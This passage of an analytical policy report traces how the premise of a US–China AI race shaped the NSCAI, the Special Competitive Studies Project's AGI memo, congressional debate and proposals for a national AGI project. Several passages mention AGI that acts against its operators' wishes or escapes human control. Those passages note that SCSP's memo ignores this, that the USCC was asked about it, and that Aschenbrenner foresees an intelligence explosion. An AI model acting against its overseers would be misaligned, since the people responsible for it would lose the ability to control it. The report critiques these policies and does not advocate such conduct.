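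Leach uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Some of the examples come close to the competition premise. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, asked senators to balance security risks and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned against copying China's approach to regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted American AI to strengthen democracy. Eric Schmidt and Robert Work made much the same point in 2021 when they called the AI contest "a values competition".

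Other examples have little to do with China, so the theme is broader than the premise. Leach includes a remark by Sam Altman of OpenAI that new laws should not stop small companies from innovating, and one by Senator Richard Blumenthal that AI is a form of expression. Leach did not count how often each theme appeared, so the study shows that senators and witnesses used such arguments but not whether the arguments dominated. Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, with ten of the 16 from the technology industry. Leach also did not try to trace the theme back to the commission.

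Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, did not expect anyone to pause AI development. He compared the industry to a gold rush in which "everybody's trying to get to the gold". His reason was competition between companies, which would make a pause hard to arrange even if China had no AI industry.

### What companies told the White House

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a new AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the replies of four large companies to show how thoroughly the industry had adopted the language of national security. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and pointed to China's progress. The quoted passage from Amazon was milder and recommended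 "technological dynamism and open markets".

The companies made policy requests along with these warnings. OpenAI argued that state AI laws could weaken the country's economy and security, and Google asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to the rapid use of AI and to secure more energy for it. But Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies work with companies on security, and Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess powerful AI systems quickly. The premise can thus support demands for more government testing as well as fewer rules.

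Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the race to justify what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. The quotations support this for OpenAI and Google, but they were selected from more than 10,000 comments to the White House, and Abiri did not count how many made the same argument. The request for comments also stated the government's goal. President Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google repeated that phrase in its reply. A company that wants something from the government will naturally present it as serving the government's goal, so these comments are better evidence of what companies thought would persuade the White House than of what they believed.

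### The 2025 Action Plan

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treats the competition premise as official policy. Its introduction says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The commission had used almost the same reasoning in 2021.

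The policies are less similar. The plan mainly proposed removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies quickly, and selling American AI to allies. The commission had put far more weight on public money for research and on skilled immigration, a subject the plan leaves out. The commission had also proposed a regular dialogue with China. The plan compares the AI race to the space race, a comparison the commissioners had rejected. Some of the commission's concern for reliability remains in the plan's proposals for research on how AI systems work and for government tests of the most advanced models.

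Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who co-wrote the plan, had worked on AI policy in Trump's first administration. In February 2019, a month before the commission first met, that administration issued an order on "American leadership" in AI. So the plan's goal could have come from Trump's own earlier policy.

### Congress in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024 the premise had support in both parties. The House AI task force, led by a Republican and a Democrat, published its report that December. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described the report's proposals as focused on "the global race for leadership in AI innovation". Abiri reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win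 against China".

Agreement on the goal did not lead to agreement on policy. That same month, the House voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would lose to China without the ban. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Senators had various reasons, including states' rights and protecting children, and nearly all of them found those reasons stronger than the argument about competing with China.

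Some members of Congress have since put safety first. In September 2025 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to submit their systems for federal testing before release. Hawley had earlier proposed cutting American AI off from China almost completely, so he clearly did not think strict domestic rules meant losing to China. The bill was a large shift for Blumenthal, who in 2023 had doubted that anyone could slow the rush to develop AI.

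The 2026 defence act also has mixed aims. It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Many are meant to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, but others require standards and policies to govern it. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials, whose work includes developing a policy for evaluating advanced AI.

Outside Congress, both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI executives and investors, had raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. Its offshoot, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign to promote federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios's *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). *Wired* found that a marketing agency working for the group had offered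 lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article about the *Wired* investigation, quotes a sample script that ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

On the other side, Public First Action, which favours stronger safety rules, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website reports that Anthropic gave $20 million of this, for public education only, and that the two groups' policy differences were subtler than support for or opposition to regulation. After the November elections, the news site Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. This casts some doubt on how much voters cared about winning an AI race, although Transformer also thought that AI had decided few of the elections.

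### Other explanations for the premise

The commission is one of several possible reasons so many people in Washington came to see AI as a race with China. The dates help to tell these reasons apart.

The Pentagon's strategies of 2014 to 2018 preceded the commission and already contained its main idea. The commissioners took it from those strategies, and anyone else could have done the same. China's own statements are almost as old. Besides the 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, Abiri cites an October 2018 speech in which President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. American officials who read these documents had reason to worry even without the commission.

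Companies were also using the argument before the commission existed. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for his Senate testimony in April 2018 included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In June 2025 the Fortune journalist Goldman (2025) described large AI companies and Washington's political establishment as "fusing interests". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, considers the national-interest argument a cover for concentrating power and funding in a few firms.

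Lobbying is a good explanation for the demand for fewer rules, but not for export controls, which cost American companies sales. Jin and colleagues note that licensing rules for one Nvidia chip designed for China led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Officials who imposed such losses on one of the country's most valuable companies presumably believed themselves that the US was in a contest with China.

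ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the chip controls, so it cannot have caused them. It does explain why AI policy, which had mostly interested defence and technology committees, became a subject for ordinary legislators. In 2023 the Senate held televised hearings on it. According to Abiri, the race argument has spread since 2022, by which time the commission had closed. If that is right, the commission's reports did not make the argument dominant on their own.

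In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, and on 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion in response. The release made the race with China seem close and gave companies an example to use in their comments to the White House. But Trump had signed his order on AI dominance four days before the market fell, so DeepSeek reinforced a policy he had already chosen.

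The defence acts would probably look different if Congress had never created the commission, because few other people were drafting provisions on subjects such as recruits' aptitude tests. The premise that the US is in a military competition with China over AI would almost certainly have spread anyway. The commission may have made it more respectable, since leaders of both parties in Congress had chosen most of its members and the commissioners approved the final report unanimously. In 2021, a legislator who wanted to argue that America must win could cite an official report of several hundred pages instead of a speech by a general or a technology executive.

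## What did the successor think tank carry forward, and how did it turn to AGI?

Eric Schmidt announced SCSP on 5 October 2021, four days after the commission dissolved. He became SCSP's chairman, and Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became its president. Much of the commission's staff moved with Bajraktari. They kept the belief that the United States must win a technology contest with China. Over the next three years they set a deadline for the contest, and in January 2025 they extended the contest to AGI, which the commission had thought was decades away.

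### A private body with the same leaders

SCSP is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's private foundation. It is modeled on the Special Studies Project, a Rockefeller-backed study that Henry Kissinger led in the 1950s. In SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), Schmidt and Bajraktari described Kissinger's project as a bipartisan attempt to define the country's main problems while an ideological rival was trying to match its nuclear weapons, and they saw AI and China in similar terms.

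SCSP chose advisers from both parties. Its board of advisers included Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman, and Mac Thornberry, the Republican who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. It also included Michèle Flournoy, who had been a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, and Nadia Schadlow, the main author of the 2017 National Security Strategy, which had presented China as a challenger before the commission existed.

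Moving the work to a private think tank removed most of the outside checks on it. Courts had required the commission to announce its meetings and answer requests for its records, but the laws they applied don't cover a think tank that the government did not create. Schmidt no longer had to file a financial disclosure with government ethics officials for his role. Congress had told the commission to consider ethics, the laws of war and the risk of escalation, but SCSP could choose its own subjects.

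SCSP's reasoning is harder to check than the commission's. The public knows that in 2019 Schmidt relayed Jeffrey Ding's doubts about China's strength only because a privacy group sued for the commission's records. Outsiders have no right to see SCSP's emails, so they can't use them to check whether anyone there had similar doubts about its later work on AGI.

SCSP, however, kept the commission's audience. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, and the deputy defence secretary spoke at its 2022 summit. SCSP also gave the Australian Strategic Policy Institute a grant for its Critical Technology Tracker, which compares countries' research. The tracker is therefore not a wholly separate source of evidence about China, though the grant does not show that SCSP influenced the results.

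### How 2025 to 2030 became the decisive period

The commission had forecast in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years. SCSP turned this forecast into a fixed period. Its first main report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), aimed to improve the U.S. position by 2025. Also in 2022, SCSP's analysts picked twelve technologies they believed would drive the competition from 2025 to 2030, and they rated both countries on them again in *Welcome to the Arena* (2025). In an event listing, SCSP called those years "the critical window". By May 2024 it was writing that "success between 2025 and 2030 is critical".

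The dates match the targets in the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which called for some world-leading Chinese AI by 2025 and for China to lead the world by 2030. Lin (2025) quoted both targets on SCSP's behalf in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, given to a permanent body that advises Congress on China. But a government's target date is weak evidence of when a contest will end. SCSP wrote that the United States had lost ground in 5G networks, electric vehicle batteries and commercial drones without necessarily becoming "a permanent follower". If a country can recover from such losses, five years need not decide the outcome.

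SCSP modelled the May 2024 report on NSC-68, a secret 1950 paper that set out the US strategy for containing the Soviet Union. SCSP cited the purpose of NSC-68 as one of the report's inspirations and quoted Dean Acheson, secretary of state at the time, who said that purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision. It is therefore fair to read the report as advocacy.

The report presents three options for the United States: continue as before, withdraw from the world, or mobilise the technology, economies and armed forces of the free world. SCSP recommended mobilisation. It did not list competing while negotiating limits with China as an option, although in 2021 the commission had proposed talks with China on military AI. SCSP also wrote that "constant red-teaming of risks of escalation is counterproductive", meaning that officials spend too much time imagining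 how a crisis might grow. The commission had treated escalation as one of the main dangers of military AI.

SCSP acknowledged that China had serious problems, including a property crisis, a shrinking population and high youth unemployment. It thought China might never become the world's largest economy, but warned that these problems could make the country more aggressive. This reasoning supports mobilising whether China is strong or weak, so new evidence about China's strength would do little to change the recommendation.

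The commission had never defined winning, and SCSP tried to. In 2022 it said that losing would mean China dominating the future economy, authoritarianism spreading, and the US military losing its technological edge. Two years later it described victory as a world of prosperous democracies with secure supply chains, an open internet, and enemies who do not dare to attack. An official could not use that description to tell whether the country was winning in a given year, though SCSP's ratings of individual technologies come closer to measuring this.

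### How SCSP scores who is ahead

For each technology, SCSP's analysts judged who was ahead in January 2025 and which way the contest was moving, and said how confident they were in each judgement. Seven of the twelve ratings follow.

| Technology | Who was ahead | Confidence | Expected direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced batteries | China | High | Towards an even contest | Low |
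| Advanced manufacturing | China | High | Towards China | Medium |
| Commercial drones | China | High | Towards China | High |
| 5G networks | China | High | Towards China | High |
| Artificial intelligence | Contested | Moderate | Contested | Moderate |
| Biopharmaceuticals | Contested | Moderate | Contested | Moderate |
| Fusion energy | United States | High | Towards an even contest | Low |

Strong evidence supports China's leads. In 2023 it could make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, compared with 93 in the United States, and its factories installed as many industrial robots as the rest of the world combined. The size of its 5G lead, however, depends heavily on the measure. China had more than 4 million base stations and the United States about 100,000, but download speeds were only slightly higher in China, at 139 megabits a second compared with 123.

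The rating for AI is harder to justify. In its key findings, SCSP listed AI among the fields where the United States "maintains leadership", but in the detailed analysis it rated AI "contested". Over the previous five years, American companies had produced most of the world's foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses). In 2023, private investment in AI was almost nine times greater in the United States than in China. SCSP wrote that Chinese models were competing with "second-tier" American ones.

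American fusion companies had a similar advantage. They had raised more than $6 billion, compared with $580 million for Chinese companies. SCSP said with high confidence that the United States led in fusion, even though China's government was spending nearly twice as much on it as Washington. The analysts said they used different evidence for each technology, but their note on method doesn't include the weights. They may have had good reasons for treating the AI race as closer than the fusion race, such as how quickly Chinese models were improving. Without the weights, readers can't check whether "contested" means the same thing in both cases.

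Lin presented these results to Congress's China commission in February 2025. He said China led in four of the twelve technologies, all of which depend heavily on infrastructure and manufacturing, and called AI "hotly contested".

### The first steps towards AGI

SCSP had taken up AGI in the May 2024 report. It expected AI "agents" that could make plans, remember them and use digital tools to carry them out, and thought this progress might lead to a system with general abilities "in virtually all tasks". It also warned, in a footnote, that agents from different developers could interact with "catastrophic" results.

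SCSP wrote that because rivals hoped to reach AGI first, it was "imperative that the AGI narrative does not predominantly focus on the risks". It listed the Manhattan Project, the space race, the internet and the Covid-19 vaccines as examples of what the United States could do when government, universities and companies worked together. It also said that American AGI must respect the country's laws and values, but gave the need to compete as the reason for acting quickly.

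Predicted dates for AGI were also getting earlier. In January 2025 SCSP wrote that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027", citing an interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei was well placed to know how fast the technology was improving, but his company also raised money from investors based on such expectations.

### Three comparisons with China

The AGI memo appeared in January 2025 in SCSP's *Memos to the President*, a series for the incoming administration. Its web version is titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. In *Seizing the Tech Future*, the cover letter to the series, Bajraktari presented the memos as a continuation of work begun at the commission in 2018. He gave them a single goal, to put the United States on course to win the AI competition.

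SCSP wrote in the memo that it expected the "next level of AGI" in 2025, citing a blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and an article by Bajraktari himself. The levels come from a Google DeepMind scale that runs from "emerging" AGI, roughly the chatbots of 2023, to "superhuman". The level above "emerging" is a system about as good as a typical skilled adult at most mental tasks. SCSP's forecast may have been less dramatic than it sounds, but SCSP wrote its proposals for a technology that would decide the balance of power for a century.

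SCSP compared the United States and China on current AI, national ambition and infrastructure. It judged current AI by language models, private investment, new companies, patents and publications, and concluded that the United States led "for now". The United States was clearly ahead in investment and had produced most of the leading models, but SCSP warned that American patents and publications "could start to slip" and that a DeepSeek model had reportedly beaten one of OpenAI's.

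SCSP thought China was ahead in ambition because it had "at least two national programs" to build AGI and the United States had none. The two were the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. SCSP cited only the institutes' own websites for them, and gave no budget, staff numbers or computing power for either. An institute's stated aim of building AGI is evidence of ambition, but several American companies stated the same aim and had far more money than most research institutes. SCSP counted only government programmes, so it left out these companies, which were the main American effort.

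A few weeks later, DeepSeek's success weakened this part of the argument. Lin repeated the claim about the two programmes, but he also told Congress's China commission that DeepSeek had no direct connection to the government, which he contrasted with the usual picture of state-led innovation in China. The Chinese company that most alarmed Washington was therefore a poor example of the national organisation that SCSP wanted the United States to match.

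SCSP found that each country led in some areas of infrastructure. The United States had better chips, half of the world's largest data centres and the leading cloud companies. China generated about twice as much electricity, had many more 5G base stations and was heavily subsidising its chip industry. Some of these measures have little bearing on AGI. Total electricity output does not show how much is available for data centres, and 5G helps deliver AI to users but does little to help build it. SCSP also claimed that China was spending at least twice as much on chips as the US government, but its source was a 2020 report, published two years before the CHIPS and Science Act.

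### Several Manhattan Projects

SCSP wanted the government to fund several large AGI programmes at once, which it called "moonshots" and modelled on the Manhattan Project. Their purpose would be to acquire AGI for national security. The main proposals for running and paying for them were:

- a "world-class" computing cluster for AGI on a military base in the Washington area, under a general who would answer to the president's AI adviser
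- a steering committee of scientists and technologists, which would work for six months and report directly to the president
- a small team of strategists in the vice president's office to follow related technologies, such as energy and chips
- new funds to pay for the programmes, and a national infrastructure bank to lend to large AGI projects and invest in them

The plan follows the history of the atomic bomb quite closely. Its steering committee is modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, in which civilian scientists ran early American uranium research. The army took over the bomb project in 1942 under a general. SCSP's more recent model for military leadership was Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. SCSP chose a military base because the government could approve construction there quickly and would have ready access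 to the results.

Running several programmes at once helps when nobody knows which method will work, and the Manhattan Project itself tried several ways of making material for a bomb. SCSP also argued that several programmes were affordable because AGI is "not a pure hardware game". That argument is hard to reconcile with its comparison of infrastructure, where it treated chips, data centres and electricity as central to future leadership in AGI. SCSP called its plan affordable but gave no price for the cluster or any other programme, whereas the commission had put figures on most of its main proposals in 2021.

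The memo also leaves the role of companies unclear. To "acquire" AGI could mean buying it from OpenAI or Google, or building it on the military base. SCSP listed "the nationalization issue" at the end of its recommendations as something for the government to clarify, so a president who accepted the memo would still have had to decide who would own the AGI.

### Attacking and withholding AGI

SCSP wanted the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others had "weaponized against the United States". It mentioned platforms for biological weapons, autonomous cyber attacks and propaganda. A government would want a way to stop such attacks, but it would be hard to decide which systems qualify, since an AGI that can do nearly any mental task could help with both medical research and a cyber attack. "Delay" also suggests acting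 against an unfinished system, whose purpose would be hardest to judge.

SCSP cites page 43 of the commission's final report for these threats. The commission had warned about them, but it was writing about the AI of 2021, and the main responses it proposed were defensive. The citation therefore supports SCSP's list of dangers much better than its plan to attack foreign AGI.

To keep AGI out of rivals' hands, SCSP proposed treating it like chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The agencies that try to stop the spread of those weapons would also cover AGI and look for "chokepoints", points where the United States controls something a rival needs. Strict export controls would cover source code, hardware designs and training data. SCSP also asked for stronger security in laboratories and rules to protect model weights, the numbers a trained model needs to run.

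These measures would be harder to enforce against software than against uranium or nerve gas, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. Models with published weights are even harder to control. SCSP recognised the problem and asked the government for "a simple position" on them, but did not propose one. Eight months earlier, it had warned that too much regulation of open models would hurt American innovation.

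### What the memo says about human control

SCSP did not explain how the United States would keep its AGI under human control. The memo uses the word "controllable" only once, when it describes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence as "dedicated to building safe and controllable AGI systems". SCSP cited the institute as evidence of China's ambition and did not propose an American equivalent.

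SCSP's security proposals deal with people who might steal, sabotage or misuse AGI, but not with an AGI that acts against its operators' wishes. The closest proposal is a call for international cooperation, including "norms and standards to mitigate global risks", but SCSP did not name the risks or say whether China would take part. It did not ask for tests before the military used an AGI or for limits on what the system could do. It also did not repeat the commission's demand that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

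SCSP had worked on AI governance before the memo. In 2023 it published a method for identifying the uses of AI with the largest effects on society, good or bad. The memo's six pages limited what it could cover, but it still addressed intellectual property, university research security and an infrastructure bank. The commission's 2021 warning about brittle, poorly tested systems applies even more strongly to the general-purpose systems that SCSP wanted to put under military command.

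### The memo beside the commission's 2019 report

The commission's first interim report, of November 2019, shows how far the argument had moved in just over five years.

| Subject | The commission in 2019 | SCSP's memo in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The US is in a "strategic competition" and should preserve its advantages | The US must win and "secure dominance for the next century" | Kept and hardened |
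| Economic importance | AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity | AGI is the next general-purpose technology, after electrification and digitisation | Kept |
| Kind of AI | Narrow systems; AGI set aside | AGI, with the next level due within a year | Added |
| The Manhattan Project | A contrast: AI was "not hidden" in a secret programme | A model for several programmes | Reversed |
| Data | More data brings "diminishing returns" and may not give China a wide advantage | "The data advantage goes to China" | Caveat dropped |
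| Openness | Restrictions should be "narrowly tailored" to specific threats | "Strict" controls on code, designs and training data | Mostly dropped |
| Ties with China | The choice between keeping and cutting ties is not "binary" | No discussion of which ties to keep | Dropped |
| Hostile AGI | Did not arise, because AGI was set aside | Options to destroy, disrupt or delay it | Added |

Some of these changes were reasonable responses to events. Between 2019 and 2025, ChatGPT was released, AI systems became far more capable, and Chinese models improved greatly. A think tank on AI that still ignored AGI would have been neglecting its subject. The commissioners had also never objected to large government programmes, so SCSP could cite the Manhattan Project without abandoning a principle.

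SCSP's reasons for dropping the caveats are less clear. It gave China the advantage in data because of its large population and looser rules, without addressing the commission's earlier doubts. The memo also left out the commission's 2021 proposals for talks with China, which the commission had made when it was already using the language of winning. Bajraktari led the staff of both bodies, so SCSP almost certainly knew about those proposals. The memo was short and meant to persuade a new administration, which may explain why it repeated the commission's ambitions but left out most of its qualifications.

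The think tank's chairman, Schmidt, did not keep supporting the memo's central model either. In March 2025 he co-wrote a paper arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### SCSP's position in 2026

In 2026 SCSP replaced its twelve-technology comparison with Tech Scorecard. SCSP's *Project Overview* compared the scorecard to the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, a defunct agency that Congress authorised in 1972 to give it technical advice. SCSP argued that US intelligence agencies study only China's abilities, while many private indexes measure only one thing, such as research or investment. The scorecard rates each country on innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and "national leverage". SCSP described the method as standardised and repeatable, which should make ratings of different technologies easier to compare than they were in 2025.

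SCSP's early results included a June finding that the United States had a narrow and shrinking lead in quantum technology, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Still Leads in Quantum Technology, But China is Closing the Gap* (2026). The commission had used nearly the same words about AI in 2021. Both judgements could be correct, but a lead that is about to disappear is also the most useful finding for an organisation that wants the government to act.

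Bajraktari discussed AI with Jake Sullivan at a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026. Graham Allison moderated; he and Schmidt had written the 2020 paper on China that the commission cited. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), both speakers agreed that the United States was still ahead in the most advanced models. Sullivan put the lead at about six months and attributed it mostly to American access to chips. Bajraktari called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

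Bajraktari was more worried about cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. He said that China takes a technology, builds it at scale at home and then sells it worldwide at a very low price, as it had done with 5G, drones and solar panels. The comparison is useful for thinking about who will win foreign customers but less so for judging who will build the most capable AI, because China won those earlier contests largely through manufacturing. Bajraktari wanted the United States to be more "aggressive" in working with its allies on a "common technology stack", a shared set of chips, models and software.

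Sullivan spent more time on the danger of the race itself. He said the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes the necessary safety steps. He did not think China was ready for an agreement on the pace of AI development, but he expected the two countries would eventually have to negotiate. In 2022 Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips. Four years later he still valued the lead, but he no longer thought it would be enough without diplomacy. The Crimson reported no reply from Bajraktari on that point.

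## How did later proposals for a national AGI project take up the premise?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and defended a national AGI project in a June 2024 essay. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), the permanent body that advises Congress on China, made such a project its first recommendation. SCSP's AGI memo called for one in January 2025. Gladstone AI, a small company that studies the security risks of advanced AI, published the most detailed plan in April 2025.

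The USCC, Aschenbrenner and Gladstone all wanted the United States to build AGI, or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), before China did. Only the USCC's case depends entirely on that rivalry. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone also gave reasons for government control that would hold even if China had no AI industry, and they seem to have learned more from AI companies and AI safety researchers than from the NSCAI.

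### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a forecast about technology and turns to China much later. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar gain, so that "effective compute" grew about tenfold a year. He expected effective compute to grow roughly 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027, ten times what those rates alone would give. He thought models might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by then.

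Hundreds of millions of copies of such a model could work on AI research at once, and Aschenbrenner thought they might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. The military argument depends on it because the resulting superintelligence could then be used to develop weapons, fitting a century of military invention into less than a decade.

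The commission claimed that AI confers first-mover advantages, but it had no argument like Aschenbrenner's to support the claim. If AI can speed up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one, and "winning" would have a definite meaning. The argument is weakest on speed, because AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and weapons need factories and field tests. Either stage could take much longer than Aschenbrenner expected. He acknowledged that such frictions might slow things down, but thought the advantage would be decisive anyway.

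The China chapter of *Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years and thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. He expected such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to find submarines at sea or sabotage missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

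The Gulf War is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology was so effective partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. To disarm China, the United States would have to build and deploy its new sensors and drones in large numbers, and China could see this happening and respond before they were ready. Aschenbrenner answered that robot factories would make the weapons very quickly, which makes his argument depend on a second breakthrough.

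In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading Western laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and he compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. Democratic allies would take part, much as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb in 1943. Aschenbrenner wanted more political oversight than the atomic bomb project had, including Senate confirmation of the new project's senior officials.

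He treated China's entry into the race as a future possibility. He judged the best Chinese models of 2024 to be comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, and discussed what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He thought China could then catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He expected the party to be prompted by visible progress in AI, including trillion-dollar computing clusters built mostly by American companies, so by his own account the American effort would help bring China into the race.

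Much of his case for a government project does not depend on that rival. He thought a company's chief executive should not command the most powerful weapon ever made. He expected North Korea and others to steal superintelligence from any laboratory without state protection. He also feared that competition between American companies would lead them to neglect safety.

None of these reasons requires haste. Aschenbrenner valued a lead over China partly because it would let the United States slow down. The country could spend six months making sure a system was safe if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. If China were not racing, the United States would already have that time, and his main objection to a pause would be much weaker. He dismissed a treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break it quickly and gain a decisive advantage. He wanted to offer China a deal only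 once it was clear that the United States would win.

Aschenbrenner also stood to gain financially from the construction he was recommending. In *Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he mentioned a large leveraged bet he had made on Nvidia in early 2023. By October 2025, he was running a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion that shared the essay's name (Fortune, 2025). Someone who sincerely expected an AI boom would invest in it, so these investments are poor evidence that money shaped his opinions.

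### The USCC's first recommendation

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, the USCC proposed that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The chapter recommended two specific measures. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund them. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority under American defence production rules, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

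The USCC did not name an agency to run the programme, propose a budget or set a date. Its definition of AGI was also unclear. It described systems "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, then said these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only equalled people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, so officials could not use the definition to decide whether the programme had succeeded.

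The USCC was just as general about the promised advantage. It said that leadership in AI could reshape the global balance of power, and that military AI might help either country in a war in the Indo-Pacific. Both claims are about AI as a whole, and the USCC did not explain what AGI would add or why being second would be disastrous. Aschenbrenner had put the most effort into that part of the argument.

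Critics objected that the USCC had barely argued for its own first recommendation, and the report bears them out. It runs to 793 pages and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation. The evidence on China in the chapter is about AI in general, and much of it points to an American lead:

- **Chips:** the United States and its partners were ahead. The USCC quoted an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.
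- **Computing power:** the United States led in total, though several Chinese cloud companies were strong.
- **Models:** the United States led the world, and China had many public and private efforts to catch up.
- **Data:** each country had some advantages.

The USCC also noted that government-led investment in the Chinese chip industry had passed $150 billion in ten years, and that in 2024 China's premier announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through industry. This shows that China wanted to be strong in AI and was paying for it, but that is a different aim from building a machine that can do everything people can. The chapter refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The error does not affect the argument, but it suggests that few AI specialists checked the text.

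The commissioners made stronger claims in interviews than in their report. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong and Martina quoted the USCC commissioner Jacob Helberg as saying that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report contains no evidence for that statement. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military.

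The best defence came from the commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues. In an interview that Axios (2025) published in February, he said the United States should assume that China's progress could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. DeepSeek's model had startled Washington the month before, which gave his argument some support.

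Kuiken was right that governments often have to act before they have proof. But his argument would justify the same programme whatever the intelligence agencies found, since a lack of evidence would only mean the surprise had not come yet. It also supports precautions better than it supports a race. A government that fears surprise could spend more on watching Chinese laboratories and protecting American ones, and both would be useful even if China turned out to be far behind.

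Axios asked how the commissioners had accounted for the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the technology than the Chinese government, and that there were risks to confront along the way. US ownership does not help, however, if the owner cannot control AGI. Randall Schriver, the USCC's vice chair, said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

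The USCC gave no reason for the government to take part except that China was racing. Its chapter mentions that AI could add trillions of dollars to the world economy, but companies were already investing heavily to earn that money.

### Gladstone's plan

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, came to the subject out of concern about AI's dangers. In March 2024, their company published a report commissioned by the State Department that recommended legal limits on how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) set out how the government might build superintelligence safely. It drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and AI researchers.

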